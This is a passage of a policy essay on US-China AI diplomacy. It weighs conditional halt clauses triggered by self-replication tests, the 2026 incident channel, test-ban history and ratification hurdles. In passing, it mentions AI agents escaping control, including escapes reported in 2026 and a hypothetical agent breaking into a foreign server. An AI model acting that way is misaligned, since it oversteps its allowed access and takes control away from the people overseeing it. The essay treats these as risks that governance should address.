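But it would not slow AI down much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal using the forecasting group AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The exact figures depend on the model, but the delays are short because researchers carry on during each wait with the previous system, which is only slightly worse. The 60-day version would provide about a third of a year, while Amodei had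 argued in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

### A sample clause

A duty that begins when a trigger is met needs five parts: an indicator, someone to measure it, a rule for deciding whether the trigger has been met, the duty itself, and a condition for ending the duty. A clause for a treaty between the United States and China might read as follows (the numbers are only illustrations).

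> **Halt on large training runs**
>
> 1. *Indicator.* This article applies to any AI system that completes at least half of the self-replication tasks in Annex A without human help.
> 2. *Measurer.* The Parties' safety institutes shall jointly test every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, at least once a month during training and again before deployment.
> 3. *Decision rule.* If both institutes report that a system has completed at least half of the tasks, the trigger is met. If only one does, a panel of five scientists appointed by the Parties at ratification shall decide by majority within seven days. If the panel does not decide in time, the trigger is met.
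> 4. *Duty.* Within 48 hours after the trigger is met, each Party shall halt every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in its territory and confine the system to secure facilities.
> 5. *End condition.* The halt ends when both institutes certify that developers can detect and stop copies of such a system, or after 180 days, unless the Parties agree to extend it.

**The indicator** is what the testers look for. The clause sets it at half the tasks so that the halt begins before a system can reliably spread by itself. The Carnegie Endowment calls this margin a "buffer". Tests are generally easier than real conditions, so a model that does fairly well on them may still be some way from being able to spread reliably in practice.

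**The measurer** produces the evidence on whether the trigger has been met. With joint testing, neither government has to take the other's word for a result. But Chinese testers would have to work on American models and American testers on Chinese ones, which both governments may refuse. A weaker version would let each institute test its own country's models while the other watched.

**The decision rule** gives a test result legal effect. Its last sentence is the most important because it settles what happens if the panel is deadlocked or never meets. If no decision meant no halt, a government could block a halt by telling its scientists not to attend. The clause instead makes a halt the default, much as snapback automatically restores suspended measures unless a vote stops it. The panel has five seats for two countries, so the parties would still have to agree on who fills the fifth.

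The duty to halt here falls on everyone, whereas the pause in the 2025 treaty applies only to the model that the institutes judge too risky. The leading company would usually build such a model first, so it would have to stop while its rivals caught up. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 180-day pause on a single American model could therefore use up half or all of that lead. A general halt would roughly preserve the lead, which would suit Washington better than Beijing.

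**The end condition** matters most to reluctant signatories, who will worry that a temporary halt would become permanent. The 180-day limit reassures them, but a government that dislikes the halt could wait it out instead of fixing the problem. Without the limit, either institute could prevent training from restarting by refusing to certify. Drafters will have to choose which risk to accept.

### Racing to the brink

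Critics object that conditional agreements let everyone race to the edge of danger and hope to stop there. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 85 doesn't help, because the driver doesn't know where the edge is.

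Supporters reply that the trigger should be set well before AI becomes dangerous. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes one way to do this. The red lines would come from a list that scientists drew up in Beijing. Its proposed bans include AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously. Early-warning thresholds would mark when a model might be getting close to a red line.

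Whether this works depends on how fast AI improves between tests. Under the sample clause, a model could reach the halfway mark just after a monthly test. The institutes might not find out for 30 days, the panel could take seven more and the halt another two, for a total of 39 days. Suppose that, at the pace of progress when the parties sign, a model needs six months to get from the halfway mark to replicating reliably. The halt would then come in time. If AI doubled the pace of research, the six months would shrink to three, which is still enough. At five times the pace, they would shrink to about 36 days, and the halt would come too late.

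The parties could test more often or set the trigger lower. But a lower trigger means an earlier halt, and the conditional design was supposed to delay the sacrifices a halt requires. Doubters will sign most readily if the trigger looks far off, while people who fear a sudden jump in ability need it to be close, so no single trigger satisfies both. One that everyone accepts happily would probably take effect too late.

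The halt could also encourage the race it is meant to stop, because each company would want to be ahead when everyone has to freeze at once. Drafters could reduce this incentive by adding duties in stages, starting with closer monitoring, then limits on the largest runs, and finally a full halt.

MIRI argues against planning to pause later because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. This remains the hardest argument to answer. Frequent tests help if abilities grow gradually, but much less if a single new technique takes a model from well below the threshold to well above it.

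### A deadline for undefined red lines

Another objection is that an undefined trigger is easy to support. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The statement did not name any. Its organisers left the wording to future negotiators and gave examples separately, including a ban on AI systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Critics complained that the call amounted to asking for good regulation.

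In the call's defence, it was meant to start a negotiation, and a short public statement is a poor place to settle technical definitions. A precise statement would also have had fewer supporters.

By early December 2026, though, governments had announced no such agreement. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, the Secretary-General called for a global system of governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that participants in that summer's AI meetings generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes. The new US-China channel is for incidents, and the two governments have not attached any limit on AI to it.

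The missing definitions may not be the reason, since governments that don't want to be bound would probably have rejected a precise text too. But the vagueness meant they never had to accept or reject a particular line. Safety institutes could write the equivalent of Annex A without waiting for a treaty, and negotiators would then at least have something specific to debate.

### The nuclear test ban

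A conditional agreement is useful only if it is in force before the trigger is met, and entry into force can be delayed for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force.

The cause is Article XIV, which requires 44 named states to ratify the treaty before it can take effect. These states had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. The list was meant to ensure that the ban covered every country likely to be able to build a bomb, but it also gave each of them a veto. India objected to the clause and refused to sign. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left the treaty nine ratifications short of the required 44, including those of the United States and China. More than 170 states have ratified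 the treaty, but it is not in force for any of them.

During the years of waiting, a preparatory commission built most of a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

The drafters of an AI treaty will also be tempted to require ratification by a long list of states. Restraint makes sense for each country only if its rivals are bound too, so the drafters may want to list every state with a leading lab, a large stock of chips or a chip factory. But each state on the list could block the treaty from taking effect. If the treaty needed only American and Chinese ratification and let other states join later, just two states could block it. The two governments could apply the joint testing provisionally while their legislatures debated the rest, but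 neither could count on the halt until both had ratified.

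## Building agreement through small steps

Small steps avoid the long wait for ratification. Two governments can set up a hotline with a short memorandum and use it as soon as the equipment works, even if they never agree on anything else. If AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear, the governments will have lost very little.

The officials who would handle an emergency also get practice. A duty officer in Washington who has phoned the same counterpart in Beijing every month will know, on the morning of the imagined escape, who will answer and what that person can decide. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking".

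Regular contact can also produce shared definitions and measurements. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues), a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, surveyed and interviewed experts on AI governance. It found that cooperation is most feasible in the near future on training officials, reporting incidents and agreeing on categories of risk, because governments can do this without revealing sensitive details. The project's main case study is Latin America, so it is weak evidence about what the US or Chinese government would do.

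Finally, each side can find out, at little risk, whether the other keeps its word. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people each promise to give a million dollars to charity if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the whole million if the other doesn't follow, so they may never start. If they take turns paying $10,000, neither risks much at any point, and each payment is evidence that the payer will make the next one.

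The comparison is limited because Schelling's instalments are all the same size. A government could answer every phone call for five years and still refuse to stop its best laboratory's training run. Governments have to give up more in the later steps than in the early ones if either side is to learn much about whether the other would agree to a halt.

### The US-China channel

The most important trial of this approach so far is the incident channel between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. Relations over AI then worsened. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American models. China denied the accusation.

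Twelve days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two countries had established a dialogue. The United States had also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent did not explain how the system would work. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI and described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

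Xi came to the White House on 24 September and urged safeguards on AI, while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). Late the next night, the White House published a fact sheet on the summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists its main points on AI:

- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, with the next meeting by November
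- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents"
- an agreement to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term.

Both governments confirmed the channel on 26 September and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They differed on the name, and China's foreign ministry kept calling the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", EconoTimes reported.

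Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He presented it as a way to protect both countries from common dangers and to avoid misunderstandings between them. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could matter more than the channel, because the two countries cannot operate a capability trigger together until they agree on how to test for the capability. But China's public summary did not list testing among the dialogue's subjects, according to EconoTimes.

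It is unclear whether the November round took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the summit itself as the November round. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua's account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a session of the dialogue or the channel.

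The day after the summit, Bessent announced a different result. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. On an optimistic reading, that small step led to this larger one. However, Xinhua's account does not mention the new understanding, and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders' next chance to add details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

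### What counts as an incident

The two governments have agreed to warn each other, but they have published almost none of the details that would make a warning useful.

| Question | Public answer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which incidents qualify? | On 20 September, ones that could threaten national security. In the fact sheet, "SI incidents", with no definition. On 10 November, serious ones. |
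| Who has to report? | Bessent described each government warning the other about its own models. |
| How soon? | Promptly, with no deadline. |
| Who staffs the channel? | None |
| What happens after an alert? | None |

The second row would cause trouble in the imagined escape, because nobody knows whose model it is for the first few hours. If each government reports only on its own models, neither has to call during that time. A better rule would require a government to call when it sees a serious incident, whoever built the system.

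A call without agreed definitions could also go wrong. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared understanding of when to notify each other or how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early. Sun sees the channel as promising because the two countries don't need to trust each other first, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

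Past experience with such lines is discouraging. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The plan also leaves out the private sector, a weakness that Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies pointed out to Lim and Kok. The company running a model will often know about an incident long before its government does.

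The missing definitions also undermine the argument from Schelling. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese server and Washington did not report it. Beijing could not show that Washington had broken a promise, because the two governments have not agreed on what to report. A lack of reports might mean that there were no incidents or that nobody was reporting them. To learn whether the other side is reliable, each government needs promises specific enough that it can tell when they are broken.

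### Other steps under way

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations beforehand, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States took part at working level and emphasised adoption and economic growth.

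Participants in a later meeting at Brookings had mixed views of the event. Some saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, but others found the discussion abstract. The UN has so far mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027. An independent scientific panel may matter more in the long run. It has 40 members and a three-year remit, and it presented its first report in Geneva. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies, so that governments would treat its findings as evidence.

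AI safety institutes have gone further with practical work, mostly among American allies. The British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release in 2024. That year, several members of an international network of institutes ran the same tests on the same model, partly to see how small differences in method changed the scores. A treaty with a capability trigger would depend on this kind of testing, but China does not belong to the network.

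### From the hotline to the test ban

Supporters of small steps often point to 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and, within two months, signed their first major nuclear arms treaty. The order of events alone does not show that the hotline led to the treaty.

The hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American officials needed about half a day to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct teletype link. On 5 August, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

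But the hotline started working only on 30 August, more than three weeks after the treaty was signed, so nobody could have used it to negotiate the treaty. President Kennedy had also announced the test-ban talks on 10 June, before the two governments signed the hotline memorandum. Agreeing on the memorandum may have improved the mood a little, but it is more likely that the missile crisis frightened both governments into making both agreements.

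Other preparation did more for the treaty. In 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. They and their successors never worked out how to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, and the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. But each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater from outside the other's territory, so a treaty banning only those tests needed no inspectors. The United States and Britain had put forward a draft of such a treaty in August 1962, and the final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks.

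The case is therefore much stronger evidence that shared measurement can lead to limits than that hotlines can. It also gives some support for having a text ready.

The hotline was still worth building. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. A similar channel for AI could let one government tell the other that a strange burst of network traffic was an accident.

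### Talks that never become limits

Some people want the talks to stop there. In May 2026, shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing, the free-market think tank R Street advised in *AI Dialogue with China* that the US should talk but not sign anything. It welcomed crisis channels, voluntary norms and discussion of military AI, since none of them would constrain American developers. It worried that productive talks would drift into binding limits, which would hold back whichever country honoured them.

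R Street gives two historical warnings. The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It seemed to work for about a decade. Then Japan left and built without restriction, and the others found they had spent years planning their navies around limits Japan no longer accepted. The second is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, a defection that the complying countries did not foresee.

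R Street thinks AI is open to both dangers. A model's parameter count (the number of its weights) is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. The think tank also objects to finance ministries as negotiators. It thinks they should not set technical norms for AI safety, and fears they would negotiate formal, binding commitments because these look like summit achievements.

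The naval example is weaker than it looks. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lasted until the end of 1936, so its rivals had two years' warning. The treaty also wasn't the main thing holding back the US Navy, which was still below the limits when Congress authorised it to build up to them in 1934. Verification wasn't the central problem either, because battleships are hard to hide. R Street more or less concedes this when it complains that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

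The biological weapons example is much stronger, since the Soviet deception was enormous. But the convention had no inspectors, so it shows what can happen when countries ban something without any way of checking. Most serious AI proposals include some checks, such as tracking chips and training compute, which are easier to count than parameters, or putting inspectors inside laboratories. A small secret project could still escape all of these, so R Street is right that a treaty without good verification could leave the honest side worse off.

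This view has support inside the US government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Others see the same talks as a beginning. Ebner and colleagues describe informal diplomacy as a bridge to binding rules but not a substitute for them. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the talks would become substantive only after the two sides had built trust, and that later meetings could take up harder subjects such as AI weapons. Even Bessent said in November that the need to work on "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advances.

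People who disagree about where the talks should lead can still agree to hold them, which makes a first step politically easy. The disagreement becomes harder to avoid as the steps get bigger. If Washington has ruled out ever accepting a limit, Chinese officials asked to share how they test their models might reasonably wonder what they would get in return.

### Too slow, or in the way

The main objection to small steps is that AI may advance faster than diplomacy. Trump and Xi discussed a dialogue in May, and by mid-November their governments still had not said what counted as an incident. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to Brookings. At that pace, it would have roughly doubled between May and mid-November. If reaching a limit takes several more years of small steps, the systems it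 was meant to prevent could already exist.

Small steps can also take the place of larger ones. The partial test ban of 1963 reduced the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and pressure for a complete ban then eased. Testing continued underground, and well over half of all nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty. Governments did not open a comprehensive ban for signature until 1996. The dispute over inspections may have made a complete ban impossible in 1963, but the partial one made it easier to stop pursuing one. A government that wanted to avoid limits on AI could similarly point to a hotline as proof that it was already doing something.

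Supporters can reply that the other two approaches need much of what small steps create. A conditional agreement with a capability trigger needs tests that both governments accept and people who have run them together. An incident trigger requires someone who can ask Beijing for a company's logs and get an answer that day. Even leaders signing a finished draft after an incident would first want to know what had happened.

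This is a good defense of steps that produce definitions, tests and working contacts, but a weaker one of a channel with no public definition of an incident. Negotiators could fix that without discussing limits by agreeing on a one-page list of reportable incidents and holding a monthly practice call. American and Chinese testers could also run the same tests on a model that anyone can download, so that neither country had to open a company's systems to the other. If their scores differed, they would have time to find out why, whereas a panel facing the same disagreement under the sample clause would have seven days.

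## What governments would agree to today

Running shared tests on a downloadable model would take few resources, but both governments would still have to want to do it. The three approaches differ widely in what they require before any crisis.

| | From leaders | From legislatures | From companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf-ready draft | Permission for officials to discuss wording | Nothing | Technical advice, if asked |
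| Conditional agreement | A signature, joint testing now and a possible halt later | Ratification, and laws that allow the government to stop training | Access for auditors from the first day |
| Step-by-step approach | Permission to talk, a named contact and some shared information | Usually nothing | Incident reports, perhaps test methods |

The conditional agreement costs the most by a long way, and governments would pay much of that cost before the trigger is met.

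### What Washington wants

The US government wants to stay ahead of China, and its leaders tend to think limiting AI would mean falling behind. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. After meeting Xi that week, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Prescott, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, 2026).

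A Chinese offer to pause too would remove Bessent's reason but not Trump's. When asked whether the industry should slow down, Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Someone who holds that view could turn down even a fully reciprocal deal.

The administration does restrain American companies when it chooses to. Over the summer it restricted the release of Anthropic's Fable model, then quickly lifted the restrictions. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes an unpublished arrangement that works like a licensing system for the strongest American models, and sees it as an opening for diplomacy. The arrangement could equally make a treaty less appealing to Washington, because if it can already hold back a model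 on its own authority, a treaty would mainly add obligations to other countries.

Many American sceptics also expect a treaty to constrain the United States more than China. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that China has enjoyed the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to escape enforcement. But in May, an opinion article on the conservative American site Townhall proposed a narrow agreement, with one sentence acknowledging shared AI risk and a designated official on each side. It argued that the two countries face a common threat even if they don't trust each other. The September summit produced roughly what the article proposed.

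### What Beijing wants

China rejected the September calls for a slowdown. Its foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal "fearmongering", as Singer notes in Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). An analyst at the research group Omdia described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). China's position had not softened by December, when Gao Wen, who sits on its national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026).

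Part of the objection is to the country proposing the deal. Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in the article *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically stronger country. The "unequal treaties" of the 19th century left officials wary of any deal that might lock China into second-tier status. Chinese experts quoted by Qi went further and described both American positions, slowing AI development and racing ahead, as ways to contain China.

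But the Chinese government also worries about AI. While American AI companies were calling for restraint, China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party probably fears a rushed American model more than a Chinese one, because it thinks it has its own labs under control. If so, China has a selfish reason to want limits on American labs. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*).

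Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers took to be official. It set out two conditions. The two sides should first separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should prove that any rules bind its own companies, for instance through outside audits. A conditional agreement could meet both, since its trigger would define the threat and its auditors would work in both American and Chinese labs.

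The two governments also prefer different channels for negotiation. China wants to work mainly through the UN, though it is willing to keep talking to Washington directly, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Since Trump has rejected global control outright, direct talks are the only realistic option for now.

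Before the summit, most forecasters expected little. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a collection of views from the Center for European Policy Analysis, Kevin Allison saw no realistic path to an AI agreement beyond a hotline, a working group or a framework for more talks. He argued that the two sides define risk differently and that Beijing cares most about protecting the Party. Emily Otto was more hopeful because she expected either country to try frantically to stop an AI that was improving itself out of control. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues, "Don't count them out either".

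Singer also thinks China's refusal reflects current geopolitics and could change once its companies see catastrophic risks in their own models. This is plausible, but agreement would then depend on evidence that does not yet exist or that Chinese labs have not made public.

### Access to the labs

Both governments guard their best models, and any serious limit would require someone to check them. Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that this makes enforceable rules politically untenable for both powers. Outsiders would need access to model weights and training methods, or at least to the institution that inspects them. Both sides would have to accept oversight of their chips, and China would have to accept scrutiny of chip smuggling. Even disclosing how much compute a model took could reveal sensitive information.

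Leicht compares an AI treaty with earlier agreements on civilian technology, which mostly didn't require governments to share security secrets. An AI treaty would be closer to disarmament, where agreement has usually required dire circumstances. Researchers have made progress on monitoring that protects secrets, but a suspicious government would have to both understand the method and trust it.

Several of the companies, by contrast, want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune (2026). In Leicht and Singer, Leicht says this would first require a standard for what counts as paced development, a way to check compliance, and a government willing to remove legal barriers to coordination. Some companies have not joined the consensus, and a single defector could leave almost as much risk as before. The president might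 also use antitrust law to stop the others from cooperating. Company support therefore makes a treaty easier to design but does little to get one signed while the White House is opposed.

### Using trade to get a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) accept that China will not agree to pace AI development if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to get a mutual deal. China would slow down in exchange for escaping the throttling. The obvious tool for throttling is trade restrictions, especially on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

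The threat would at least give China something to lose by refusing, which appeals to safety alone have not done. But Washington already restricts these exports, so it would have to threaten harsher restrictions, and China would have to believe that Washington would not impose them if China complied. The threat would also confirm the suspicion that American talk of safety is a form of containment.

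Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would loosen export controls in exchange for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and notes that they did not stop China from building powerful AI, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

Both proposals would give Beijing a reason to agree by widening the difference between the chips it can get with a deal and the chips it can get without one. Washington could do this by offering more chips with a deal or allowing fewer without one. Mallaby's version has a better chance of answering the complaint about second place, because more chips would help China catch up. For the same reason, it would be harder to sell to a president who wants to preserve the US lead.

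Access to chips could also fix a weakness in the conditional agreement. In the usual version, China would admit auditors now in return for American restraint at an unknown later date. If chip access began on the same day as the audits, China would get something immediately.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

A general argument for signing early draws on *The Reason of Rules* (1985), in which the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan describe people choosing rules behind a "veil of uncertainty". People who cannot tell whether a rule will help or hurt them have a reason to pick one that is fair to everybody. Two governments that do not know which of them will build the first dangerous AI system could therefore both accept a halt. Once one of them has built it, that government will know exactly what it would give up by halting.

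The problem is that the American and Chinese governments already have a fair idea which of them each kind of halt would put at a disadvantage. American labs are ahead, so a halt on only the most dangerous model would probably apply to an American model, while a general halt would keep China in second place. Either government could be wrong about how much it would lose, since the leading country might gain the most from avoiding a disaster in its own labs, but it will negotiate based on what it believes.

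Drafters could make use of the uncertainty that remains. Nobody knows which country's banks or hospitals an escaped agent would damage most. This makes an incident trigger somewhat easier for governments to accept in advance than a capability trigger, which the leading lab will usually meet first. Even so, governments can partly guess where an incident would start, because the escapes that alarmed people in 2026 came from American companies.

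Uncertainty can also cause a deal to fail during negotiations. Leicht points to the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on a marginal subject. Once AI became politically important, senior politicians took over from the specialists, reopened the compromises and nearly stopped the law from passing. Governments negotiating a treaty over two years could change their minds several times in the same way.

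The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that states are more willing to commit to an agreement with an end date, because circumstances may change who benefits. In a random sample of treaties on security, economics, the environment and human rights, she found that states limited a treaty's duration more often when the future was more uncertain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, first ran for 25 years. Its members made it permanent in 1995, once they knew how it worked.

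Beijing might find a three-year AI treaty easier to discuss than a permanent one, because it would commit China to second place for only three years. The shorter term would also let the parties replace outdated thresholds. But an end date offers nothing to a government that expects to win the race for good within those three years. The treaty could also expire at a dangerous time, such as a month after the first serious escape by an AI.

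### Known and unknown danger points

A conditional agreement depends on governments treating a line as worth not crossing. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used a laboratory game to test when people do this. They had climate change in mind, but the game is not specific to it.

Students played in groups of ten. Each had 20 tokens, half worth €0.10 and half worth €1, which they could keep or pay into a common pool. Every token in the pool returned €0.05 to each player. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost about €15. Before contributing, players could announce non-binding pledges. In one version they knew the threshold was 150 tokens, while in another they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

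Groups mostly cooperated when they knew the threshold and mostly failed when they didn't, because uncertainty made it profitable to hold back. If the threshold is 150 and the group is on course to reach it exactly, a player who holds back one €1 token brings on the disaster and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in the wider range and the pool is inside that range, holding back one token raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average, plus the lost €0.05 return, so the player comes out €0.80 ahead. The group as a whole loses €2 to save that player €1, but every player has the same incentive to hold back.

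Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation much less. Players who knew the threshold cooperated even when they did not know how much they would lose by missing it. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in which the threshold could fall and found that groups often cooperated again once the range was small enough. Under the game's payoffs, a player no longer gains by holding back a €1 token when the range is less than about 16 tokens wide.

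An agreed trigger for AI would prevent cheating less reliably than the known threshold did among the students. In the game, crossing the line automatically caused the loss. A treaty trigger is a line that negotiators choose, and crossing it creates a duty to stop. Choosing that line does not move the real danger point, and nobody knows where that point is. A government that thinks the trigger is far too low can expect to cross it unharmed, so it still has the incentive to cheat that the students had in the uncertain version.

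The experiments give a reason to invest in measurement. If tests could show that systems become dangerous within a fairly narrow range of ability, and both governments believed the result, the trigger would be more like a real threshold. With two main governments instead of ten players, each would also bear more of the damage it caused. But the students in the experiments were equals and none could gain by crossing the threshold first, whereas the United States and China are unequal and many people in both capitals think the first to cross would gain a great deal.

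### Approval at home

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, or 67 votes if every senator attends. Neither party usually has that many seats, so a treaty needs votes from a good part of the opposition. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification, and it is very unlikely to resist the Party leadership. Chinese negotiators therefore have to worry much more than American negotiators that the other side's legislature will reject a treaty.

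Presidents often avoid the problem with executive agreements, which make up the great majority of US international agreements since the Second World War. A president can conclude some of them alone. Both houses of Congress approve others through an ordinary law, as they did for the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles.

The president's own authority should be enough for a hotline, but not for a halt on training. A 1961 US law bars the government from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or further legislation, and somebody would surely argue that the strongest AI models count as armaments. The president would also need Congress to grant the power to close private data centres. An executive agreement could avoid the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs, but a serious limit would still need a majority in each house, and in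 practice often 60 Senate votes to end debate.

Legislators have approved duties that might not begin for years. In 1949 the Senate approved the North Atlantic Treaty by 82 votes to 13, including the promise to treat an attack on one ally as an attack on all. The allies first invoked that promise in 2001. Congress can also pass laws that take effect when the president finds that a specified event has happened. The Supreme Court upheld a tariff law of this kind in 1892.

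Under the NATO treaty, however, each ally promised only to take "such action as it deems necessary", which left senators a great deal of control over the response. A duty to halt training within 48 hours would leave them almost no control, and a vaguer duty would do little good.

A further problem is that triggers changed after ratification may not be enforceable in the United States. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol were not enforceable law in American courts. If Congress approved a treaty under which safety institutes keep revising the compute threshold, a company could argue that the new figure did not bind it. Congress could address this by passing a law that requires an American agency to adopt the revisions, within stated bounds. That law would be much easier to pass beforehand than during a lawsuit from a company whose training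 run had just been stopped.

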